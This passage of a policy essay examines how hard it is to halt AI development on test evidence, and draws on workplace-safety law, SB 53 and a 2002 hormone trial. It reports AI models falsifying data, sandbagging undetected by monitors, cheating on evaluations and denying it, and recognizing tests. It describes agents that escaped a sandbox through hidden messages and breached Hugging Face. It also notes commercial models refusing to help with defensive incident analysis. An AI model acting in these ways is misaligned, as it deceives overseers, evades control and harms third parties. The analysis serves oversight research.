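The estimate of harm is the weakest step because it depends on facts that no test of the model can measure, such as how many people would try an attack and how quickly software companies fix flaws in their products. Astra can also help with the fixes. OpenAI had it write reports and patches for the flaws it found, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. The company's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership relied on an internal report when they decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. The published summary leaves out details that could help attackers. An outsider can therefore follow the reasoning from test score to capability fairly closely, but cannot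 check much of the rest.

Tests are further removed from the actual danger in biology, because no responsible developer would let a model help someone make a dangerous pathogen to see whether it could, so developers use substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In one, the model predicted the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it modified the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A high score on such tests is not enough to establish whether the model would be of great or little help to someone working with a dangerous organism and real equipment.

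### How little a clean result shows

If a developer tests a model 300 times for a harmful behavior and sees no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. This is because, if the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01. When no test fails, the upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

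If 300 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would mean ten million failures over a billion uses. The true number could also be zero, and 300 tests are too few to tell the difference. Lowering the upper bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Larger samples help, but even thousands of runs without a failure can leave room for many failures in wide use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified the data. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra never did. That result puts an upper bound of about 0.015 percent on the failure rate, which would still allow up to 150,000 failures in a billion uses. In the ordinary version of the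 task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a developer who ran only 300 tests would have had about a 60 percent chance of seeing no falsification.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and that resemblance often matters more than the number of tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorized to attack. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0 percent.

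AISI's own simulated security challenges produced a very different result. According to the system card, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. For example, it invented fake identities to get harmful code accepted into a simulated open-source project. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra took such actions more often than Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's result. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate in that fuller report as 29.2 percent.

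Nobody was harmed, since other AI models simulated everything Astra appeared to attack. But an engineer who saw AISI's figures might well have asked for a halt, and would have had little reason to ask after seeing only OpenAI's 0 percent. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

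### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. A pipe inspection does not have this problem, because the pipe's thickness does not change when an inspector arrives.

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's figure rose to 50.6 percent. A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it, so these figures would understate how often that happens. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment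 in either direction.

The problem has since got worse. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, expects later versions to recognize tests every time unless OpenAI changes course.

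A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it normally would. It might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it, although only after OpenAI told it to try. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz wondered whether sandbagging was one reason. The decline may well be innocent, but someone deciding whether to halt the model can't determine that from the score.

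Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it rightly believes are fake, AISI's results are much less alarming. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Counting on the model to be right would be risky, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

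Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The models could barely distinguish these scenarios from real use, but the study covered older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Astra may be better at recognizing tests.

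### Models that cheat

Models sometimes get a good score by breaking the rules. In a typical AISI security test, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a particular simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it checked sometimes tried to take a forbidden shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of cases. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and expected it to miss some, so the true rates are probably higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI took as a sign that training methods matter a lot.

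When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Stop-work rights are hard to apply to test results because a score can overstate a model's ability, while the way the model got that score can reveal a different danger. AISI once gave a model a test that, because of a setup error, had no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Someone looking only at the score would have seen a failed test and missed the attempted break-in.

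AISI's staff read through the records of its published capability tests to make sure cheating has not inflated the results, and as far as they know they have not missed any. This review takes time, and AISI worries that outside testers will have less time for it if developers release models more quickly. Cheating had already seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another AI testing organization.

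### Who gets to see the results

Anyone on a building site can notice a bulging trench wall, but a model that has just crossed a capability threshold looks the same as before, even to most of the engineers working on it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run on suspicion, but staff who cannot see evaluation results have little basis for suspicion. A right to halt would therefore need to come with a right to see those results.

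The rules on hazardous chemicals are a useful precedent, because a worker cannot tell by looking at a solvent that it causes cancer. OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard, first issued in 1983, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of their chemicals, label the containers and write a safety data sheet for each product. Employers must train workers to use this information and keep the sheets within easy reach during every shift. If a manufacturer learns something significant about a hazard, it has three months to add it to the sheet. A separate OSHA rule gives workers and their representatives access to records of the workers' exposure, normally within 15 working days.

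System cards are the closest thing AI developers have to a safety data sheet, but they come out late. Forlini (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that OpenAI had judged the unreleased Astra to be a Critical cybersecurity risk. The system card came out on September 3. OpenAI had been using the model internally in the meantime, when a right to halt work would have been most useful. Staff would need a version of the card from the first day anyone used the model, with updates after each round of testing.

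Staff would need more than a list of evaluation scores. A safety data sheet can simply list a chemical as toxic because toxicologists have usually settled the matter. Evaluation results are much more open to dispute, so staff would also need to know how many tests the evaluators ran, whether the safeguards were on, how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, and whether outside testers disagreed. Unlike a chemical, a model also changes with training, so last month's results may no longer apply.

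Developers have good reasons to keep some results secret. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into because many systems might still be unprotected. The chemical rules offer a reasonable compromise. A manufacturer may withhold an ingredient's exact identity as a trade secret, but must still disclose what the ingredient does to people, and must tell a doctor its identity immediately in an emergency. An AI developer could similarly tell its staff that a model had broken into a fully protected browser without telling them how.

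The legal case for giving staff access to test results is harder to make. Workers have a right to know about chemicals because they breathe them in, but an AI developer's staff may be in no more danger than anyone else. Their claim would have to rest on being among the few people able to stop the work. Perez proposes that regulators and independent evaluators should have enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Developers would probably resist extending this access to staff, since each additional reader could leak the evidence.

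Another option is to let the people who already see the evidence stop the work. OpenAI says it now uses software to monitor all of Astra's internal work for misbehavior and alert people who can stop it. This avoids sharing sensitive results with the whole company, but it depends on a few people interpreting the alerts correctly.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. This was the most serious known AI incident of the year, and no one had to interpret a test score to recognize it. The intrusion unfolded over days and left plenty of evidence, yet Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

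OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and looked for the answers to their test. Perez cites an independent investigation which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Difficult or impossible tasks seem to have encouraged this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

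OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using messages on a message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the people on call decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents caused an outage in an internal service. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

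By July 8 the agents had recreated the board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11, and spread over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company found an intruder early that week, shut it out and rebuilt the affected machines. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose they were. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because the material looked like an attack. The staff then used a freely downloadable model and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours.

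OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. On July 21, it told the public that its security team had found the unusual activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before the two teams were in touch (OpenAI, 2026).

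Better monitoring could have made a large difference. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' chains of thought, but was not using it on these tests. When the company later ran the software's current version on the records, it found that staff would have been alerted more than a day before the break-in.

A right to stop work would not necessarily have helped, because the people on call in June considered stopping the test and decided against it. The problem was that the evidence was split among different people. One team had seen the forbidden internet access in May, but the people handling the July outage had not heard about it. Similarly, at Richmond, an engineer and an inspector never met to check what a safety limit applied to. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test, so there may also have been some confusion about authority.

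Outsiders are not always the first to notice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on July 28, its security team detected unusual data transfers during a routine test and discovered that agents had been acting against real people and organizations. But in OpenAI's case, Hugging Face noticed first and had no power over the test. It removed the agents from its own systems but could not stop them at the source, and they kept working their way through OpenAI's internal network until July 19.

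## Harm that arrives later and the requirement of imminent danger

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face over a single weekend, but other AI hazards could take much longer to hurt anyone. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the harm comes only after someone uses it to make one, which may take a year or more of work. Most laws on dangerous work require the danger to be imminent, which seems to exclude a hazard like this. But safety regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades with asbestos, radiation and other exposures that kill people long after they leave the job.

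### Asbestos and the US definition

A worker who breathes asbestos dust today may develop cancer 30 years from now, when an inspector can do nothing about it. In its guidance on imminent danger, OSHA tries to allow for this delay by telling the public that harm from a health hazard "does not have to happen immediately". But it also requires an immediate or imminent threat, meaning one that could kill or badly injure someone "within a short time", perhaps before an inspector has looked into it. Read literally, that requirement excludes asbestos, even though the earlier statement covers it. The North Carolina Department of Labor's manual contains the same two provisions.

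OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* for inspectors resolves most of the conflict. It requires that exposure to the substance cause enough harm to shorten life or substantially reduce someone's health or efficiency, "though the resulting harm may not manifest itself immediately". In a fall, exposure, injury and suffering come almost at once. With asbestos, the fibers lodge in the lungs on the day the worker breathes them, and cancer comes decades later. If the fibers in the lungs count as the harm, the danger is imminent whenever a worker is about to breathe the dust. An OSHA leaflet supports this reading by including toxic substances that could cause "irreversible physical harm" among its examples of imminent danger.

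The manual's time limit is also surprisingly loose. A serious accident must be likely either immediately or before the employer would otherwise have to fix the hazard. An employer who contests a citation may not have to fix anything until a review commission issues its final order, which took nearly five years in Whirlpool's case. By that measure, an accident expected in four years could count as imminent. Inspectors probably seldom interpret the rule that broadly, and OSHA's advice to the public refers to "a short time," which suggests a stricter limit.

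The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains that employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, whether or not the danger is imminent. Imminence mainly determines whether OSHA acts faster than usual and whether a worker may refuse the job in the meantime.

### What has to be imminent in other countries

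Australian law deals with the problem more neatly, because only the exposure has to be imminent, not the harm. The states and territories have mostly adopted a model law, and AustLII's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012* (2012) gives Tasmania's version of section 84, which lets a worker stop over a reasonable concern about a serious risk "emanating from an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". A carpenter told to drill into an asbestos ceiling this afternoon can refuse, even though any cancer is decades away.

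Australia also lets trained safety representatives order their colleagues to stop. SafeWork SA's *Stopping unsafe work* explains that they may do this at once if the risk is so imminent that there is no time to consult the employer. Otherwise they must consult first. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* describes the same rule nationally. Like the US definition, this rule measures urgency against the time the ordinary process would take, but here that process is a conversation with the employer, which might take an hour.

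Canada used to have the most explicit wording on delayed illness. Until 2014, the Canada Labour Code's definition of danger covered injury or illness whether or not it immediately followed the exposure, and expressly included exposure to hazardous substances likely to cause chronic illness, disease or damage to the reproductive system. The government then replaced this with a shorter definition, which requires an "imminent or serious threat" to the life or health of a person exposed to the hazard before it can be corrected.

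When a parliamentary committee discussed the change, one member, a former teacher, recalled that schools had turned out to contain asbestos, some of it exposed. The member asked whether an employee could refuse to work "if she believes asbestos is present and could threaten her health", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. (The school was only an illustration, because the Code applies to federally regulated employers such as banks and railways.) Parliament enacted the words "imminent or serious", a test that a slow hazard can meet much more easily than the one the member described, which covered danger that was both severe and imminent. In *Correctional Service of Canada v. Ketcheson* (2016), a federal appeals officer interpreted an imminent threat as one likely to cause harm within minutes or hours, and a serious threat as one that could cause severe harm much later, sometimes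 years later. On that reading, exposed asbestos could still justify a refusal.

A refusal can fail even under generous wording. In January 2001, under the old definition, Roger Perron refused to work after news about depleted-uranium ammunition in the Balkans. Four days later, a safety officer decided there was no danger, according to the record of Perron's appeal on Lexum.

The main international treaty on the subject, the International Labour Organization's Convention 155 of 1981, sets a stricter test for workers than Canada's present law. Article 13 protects workers who leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, so the danger must be both. It does not specify whether the exposure or the illness must be imminent, and it leaves the details of protection to national practice.

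### Uranium dust in Tennessee

The main U.S. decision on slow dangers concerned a plant in Jonesboro, Tennessee, where a company called TNS made armor-piercing ammunition from depleted uranium. The metal is mildly radioactive, and inhaling or swallowing its dust over a long period may cause cancer or kidney damage. State inspectors visited the plant eight times between September 1979 and May 1981 and found deficiencies every time.

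In March 1981 the union, which represented about 100 employees, warned TNS that its members would stop work when their contract ran out unless the company corrected the safety problems. They walked out on May 1. TNS told them in July that it would hire permanent replacements, and the following February it refused to take the original workers back.

Their claim relied on section 502 of the National Labor Relations Act, under which people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides such disputes, had never before applied the section to an illness that takes years to appear. The Board eventually ruled in *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (Fox, Liebman and Hurtgen, 1999) that the workers had to believe in good faith that conditions were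 abnormally dangerous and had to have walked out at least partly for that reason. They also needed objective evidence for the belief, and the danger had to pose an immediate threat.

The Board interpreted "immediate" loosely. The dangerous conditions had to exist already and create a reasonable possibility of serious illness, but the illness itself could come later. The danger did not have to be so close that workers must leave "in one moment or face grave injury in the next". The Board observed that when exposure builds up gradually, there will probably never be one moment when leaving is obviously necessary.

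Two members of an earlier Board had suggested a stricter test in 1992. One way to pass it was to show that exposure had built up to the point where any more would pose an unacceptable risk. Fox and colleagues rejected the test because it put too heavy a burden on workers, who could hardly know when their exposure to dust had reached that point. They preferred evidence that workers could gather more easily, such as protective equipment that did not work, poor training, or violations that regulators had found and the company had not corrected.

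The Board ruled for the workers, but they lost on appeal in 2002. In *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (FindLaw), the federal appeals court accepted the Board's test, although it remarked that an immediacy requirement "defined so loosely" was not difficult to meet. It disagreed with the Board about the evidence. Average radiation doses at the plant were about one to two rems a year, above the nuclear industry's norm but well below the legal limit of five, which regulators had set with a large safety margin. The state could have closed the plant, and its inspectors had reported seven weeks before the walkout that they saw no imminent threat. The court also thought it unfair to hold TNS responsible for back pay that had built up while the Board took until 1999 to decide a case filed in 1982.

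The court was less convincing about the workers' urine tests. It described the results as within the standard the state used, but nearly a fifth of the workers had given at least one sample above that standard's "action" level.

The Board's reading of "immediate" may not last. The court upheld the Board's test largely because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so a court in another part of the country could now adopt a stricter reading.

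The TNS workers lost mainly because the measurements were mostly below an official limit, not because any illness would have been delayed. An engineer worried about a model that scored just below a capability threshold would have a similar problem, and in one respect a worse one, because the developer usually sets the threshold.

### Covid-19 in a Leeds warehouse

People with Covid-19 usually fall ill within days of catching it, so the delay causes little legal difficulty. Darren Rodgers lost a British case about Covid-19 because of where the danger was. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Dangerous workplaces*, Rodgers operated a laser cutter in a large warehouse, typically with five other people. A colleague there developed symptoms shortly before the first national lockdown in March 2020. Rodgers stayed away and refused to return until the lockdown ended, and the company dismissed him.

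British law protects employees from their first day at work if they stay away from a danger that they reasonably believe is "serious and imminent" and could not be expected to avert. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited*, Rodgers lost at an employment tribunal and again on appeal (Tayler, 2022). Birketts' *Covid 19 Court of Appeal decision on automatic unfair dismissal* explains that the appeal tribunal accepted that Covid-19 could create a serious and imminent danger. However, it found that Rodgers was worried about the pandemic in general, not the warehouse. The Court of Appeal agreed, in what Taylor Wessing (2023) called the first Covid-related safety dismissal to reach it.

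The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that a danger that exists everywhere can count, but that the employee must reasonably believe it is serious and imminent at work. This would exclude most of AI staff's worries. An engineer who fears that a model will help someone attack a city, for example, is usually no safer at home than in the office. Another part of the same British law covers employees who take appropriate steps to protect "themselves or others", but DAC Beachcroft understands the workplace requirement to apply there too.

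### Measuring time to the point of no return

Under the US definition, a danger is imminent if the harm would come before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger.

The law could judge whether a danger is imminent by when the injury would happen or by when the last chance to prevent it would pass. On Whirlpool's wire screen, these were moments apart, so the choice made no difference. With asbestos, they are decades apart. An inspector who arrives the day after a worker breathes the dust is too late to prevent the exposure, even if the cancer is 30 years off.

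AI can produce the same kind of gap. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can reliably get the copies back. The harm may come much later, but the last chance to prevent it by stopping work is just before publication. Under a halt right, a danger could therefore count as imminent if stopping work would no longer remove the hazard by the time the ordinary review could finish.

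Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in 5 days. An evaluator has good evidence that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and expects the first serious attack in about 18 months. The developer takes 21 days to review such a finding.

If the test measures time to the attack, the evaluator has about 550 days. The review needs only 21, so the danger is not imminent and the evaluator has to use the ordinary channels. The review then finishes 16 days after the weights become public, when a decision to stop is useless. If the test instead measures time to publication, the evaluator has 5 days, too few for the review, and may stop work.

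By the same figures, the halt on publication has to last 16 days, or less if the developer can speed up the review. Managers would probably accept that delay more readily than a stop with no end date.

The result may be different if the developer offers the model only through its own servers, because it can withdraw access later and the review can often continue after release. But a user could obtain dangerous instructions on the first day, and withdrawing the model would not take them back. The evaluator would then have to show that somebody was likely to obtain such instructions within the 21 days, which is much harder than pointing to a publication date.

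This test goes further than existing law. Section 13(a) applies to dangers in a "place of employment", and its wording concerns when people get hurt. The nearest precedent is OSHA's treatment of toxic substances, which can count an exposure as an imminent danger if it does permanent damage before anyone feels ill. But asbestos fibers in a worker's lungs have already physically changed a particular person, while newly published weights have hurt nobody and may never do so. A regulator or developer would have to write the test into a new rule and find some other way to judge how likely the harm was.

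### The objection that every release would be imminent

If the review takes 21 days, any open-weight release would pass the timing test in the three weeks before launch, however harmless the model. The appeals court's remark about a requirement "defined so loosely" would also apply here. An employee who disliked a launch for other reasons could always point out that it was irreversible and less than three weeks away.

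Timing is only one of the conditions. The evaluator would also have to reasonably expect death or serious harm, and show evidence that other people could examine. For most launches, an evaluator could not meet these conditions. The TNS workers met the loose timing requirement but lost because the court found their evidence weak.

The developer can also prevent a release from becoming imminent by starting the review sooner. If the ordinary review finishes a week before the publication date, nobody needs to stop work. A developer that begins a 21-day review 5 days before an irreversible step has made a scheduling mistake, and it is reasonable for the test to cover that case. New evidence may also turn up in the last week through nobody's fault, and the developer then has to choose between a short delay and an irreversible step.

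Either side could try to manipulate the length of the review. A developer might choose a two-day review, too short to find anything, and an employee might insist on a six-month study. The developer could limit this by setting in advance what each kind of review must cover and how long it may take.

The weakness of this reply is that it depends entirely on evidence, and evidence about AI models is often poor. In the TNS case, the court could compare a radiation dose with a legal limit based on long experience, but an evaluator whose model passed 86 of 226 security challenges has no equivalent limit to compare that score with. If the timing test is easy to meet, a halt right therefore needs either a demanding standard of evidence or, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, a first halt that ends quickly unless someone confirms it.

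### Misalignment that compounds

In June 2026 Anthropic warned of a slower hazard that, unlike publication, may not have a date. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, which Axios covered on June 4 in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), is about AI doing a growing share of AI development. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it was adding to its codebase. It thought that AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors without people, which it called recursive self-improvement.

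Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, such as hiding a failed test to get a better score. Anthropic warned that the rare cases of misalignment in its present models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. For instance, a model that hides failures might grade the next model's work and give high marks to answers that also hide failures. Anthropic was very unsure about this, and thought models might instead be good enough at research to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop development if they could not.

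A hypothetical example shows why staff might find it hard to call a halt. Suppose a model falsifies its results in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and the rate doubles with each generation. A tester who ran 300 tasks on the first model would have only a 3 percent chance of seeing even one falsified result. Three generations later, the chance would be about 21 percent. After seven generations, or 21 months if each took three months, the rate would be 1.28 percent and the tester would have a 98 percent chance of noticing. Each model would be only slightly worse than the one before, so no particular week would look like an emergency.

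The real rate might stay level or fall, and developers can run far more than 300 tests. But the calculation assumes that the flaw will be as easy to detect in later models as it was in the first. Anthropic acknowledged that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether misalignment was growing.

It is also hard to identify the point of no return. A developer that trains a flawed successor can go back to the old weights if it has kept them, but only while its staff can still tell which of the old models was sound. If they rely on AI to make that judgment, and the AI has the same flaw, they may already have passed the point of no return without knowing it. The evaluator in the publication example could compare 5 days with 21, but here nobody knows how much time is left before that point.

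The test that the Labor Board rejected in the uranium case had the same defect. Workers could not prove which dose would be one too many, just as an engineer cannot prove which successor model would make the danger too great. The Board's solution may also work for AI, at least in part. Staff could point to signs that the protections were failing, such as uninvestigated alerts or AI-written changes that people had approved without understanding them. Anthropic has reported that its people have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. However, the reviewer might share the flaws of the models whose work it checks.

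A developer could also create a date where none exists, by requiring each model to pass a review before it helps to build the next one. If work on the successor was due to start in 5 days and the review needed 21, staff could call a halt as they could before a publication. The developer would be treating a step it could probably reverse as if it were irreversible. The review would cause a serious delay if models came to build their successors in weeks, since it might then take as long as the work. The developer would also be judging its own model. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

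### California's SB 53

California already protects some AI employees who report a danger, and does not require the danger to be imminent. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Under section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, frontier developers may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The employee may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

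Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

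The definition sets no limit on how far off the incident may be. The evaluator who expects a biological attack in 18 months could report it now, if the attack would probably kill or injure enough people. But the further off the incident is, the harder it is for the employee to estimate the number of victims. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises the concern that employees will keep quiet because they cannot tell whether a new and uncertain risk meets the threshold.

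The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to let covered employees report a danger anonymously if they believe in good faith that it exists. But protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. An employee who reported in good faith but with little evidence could therefore be unprotected if the company identified them.

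Compounding misalignment fits the wording less well than a biological attack. An engineer could argue that it would end with a model evading its developer's control, which is on the list. But a warning that a small flaw may grow over several generations of models does not describe any particular incident, so a court might decide that the danger was not specific. The single-incident requirement could also exclude gradual harm. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a model could cause hundreds of deaths, but the risk may not be reportable as catastrophic because the deaths would occur through separate channels and at different times.

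A different provision could help with the early signs. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists four kinds. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This kind doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so an engineer who caught a model secretly altering its successor's training would have something definite to report. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

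SB 53 uses imminence only to set how quickly a developer must report a critical safety incident. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 would do little to stop the weights from being published in five days, because it protects people who report a danger but gives them no power to halt anything. A large developer must send monthly updates to an employee who reports internally, and must share the reports with its directors at least quarterly. The weights could be public for more than three weeks before the first update is due. A court can quickly order a developer to stop retaliating, but the whistleblower provisions do not authorize a similar order to block a release. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General also has no clear mandate to step in when the company has not broken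 a law.

SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes this exclusion, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful and still affect people's health today.

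An existing federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger". For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending that protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This looser standard would suit compounding misalignment much better, since the engineer would not have to identify a future incident or count its victims. However, almost any sincere safety concern might qualify. That is acceptable for a report, which at worst wastes an investigator's time, but the standard would be a poor one for letting one person halt a training run.

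## Non-physical harm and harm spread thinly across many people

California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes only harm from a single incident, so it would exclude a model that did a little harm to each of several million people. Such harm might go unnoticed, because a doctor or a teacher sees only a few of the people affected, and a few bad outcomes usually look like bad luck. Medicine has long had this problem, because many drugs raise the risk of diseases that people also get without them.

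### The hormone trial of 2002

In the 1990s, more than a quarter of American women took estrogen, alone or with the hormone progestin. They took it for menopause symptoms and on the assumption that it would reduce heart disease and dementia, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025).

The Women's Health Initiative, a research program funded by the US government, tested whether the hormones protected women's health. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) describes the trial of the two hormones together. Between 1993 and 1998, 40 clinical centers recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The centers gave 8,506 of the women a daily pill containing both hormones and the other 8,102 a placebo. The women and the clinic staff were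 not normally told who was taking which.

The trial was supposed to last 8.5 years, but it stopped after an average of 5.2. By then, 166 women on the hormones had developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 124 on the placebo. The hormone group had 38 cases a year for every 10,000 women, 8 more than the placebo group.

Over about 12 years, a doctor with 100 patients on these hormones would see roughly five breast cancers instead of four, and could not tell which was the extra one. Even if none of the 100 women took hormones, there would be nearly a one-in-three chance of five or more cases.

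The trial's own clinics were only slightly better able to detect the harm. An average center had about 210 women on the hormones, so it could expect one extra case every six years, among women its staff could not identify. Early impressions would also have been misleading, because in the first two years the women on hormones had fewer breast cancers than the others (37 compared with 47). Nearly all of the excess came in the fourth and fifth years.

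Among a million women taking the pills, the same excess would mean 800 extra breast cancers a year. CancerNetwork's *HRT Study Stopped Due to Increased Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer* quoted Dr. Rossouw, who called the increase "relatively small" for an individual woman, although the risk to the population was large.

### The monitoring board

The people who stopped the trial were not treating any of the women. Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who regularly review the results as they come in. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that the sponsor sets up the committee, but it works independently of the sponsor and the trial team. The committee can see which patients received the treatment and advises the sponsor to continue, change or end the trial.

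The Women's Health Initiative's board met twice a year. Checking a trial that often creates many opportunities to mistake chance for a real effect, so the designers had set boundaries in advance. For each disease, they decided how extreme a statistic comparing the two groups had to be before the board should consider stopping. They used the O'Brien-Fleming method, which sets a very demanding boundary at first and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. They also required less evidence of harm than of benefit, allowing an overall false-alarm chance of 5 percent for harm and 2.5 percent for benefit.

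At the tenth review, on May 31, 2002, the test statistic for breast cancer was −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32 (negative numbers indicate harm). In a single review, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad in about one in 1,400 trials.

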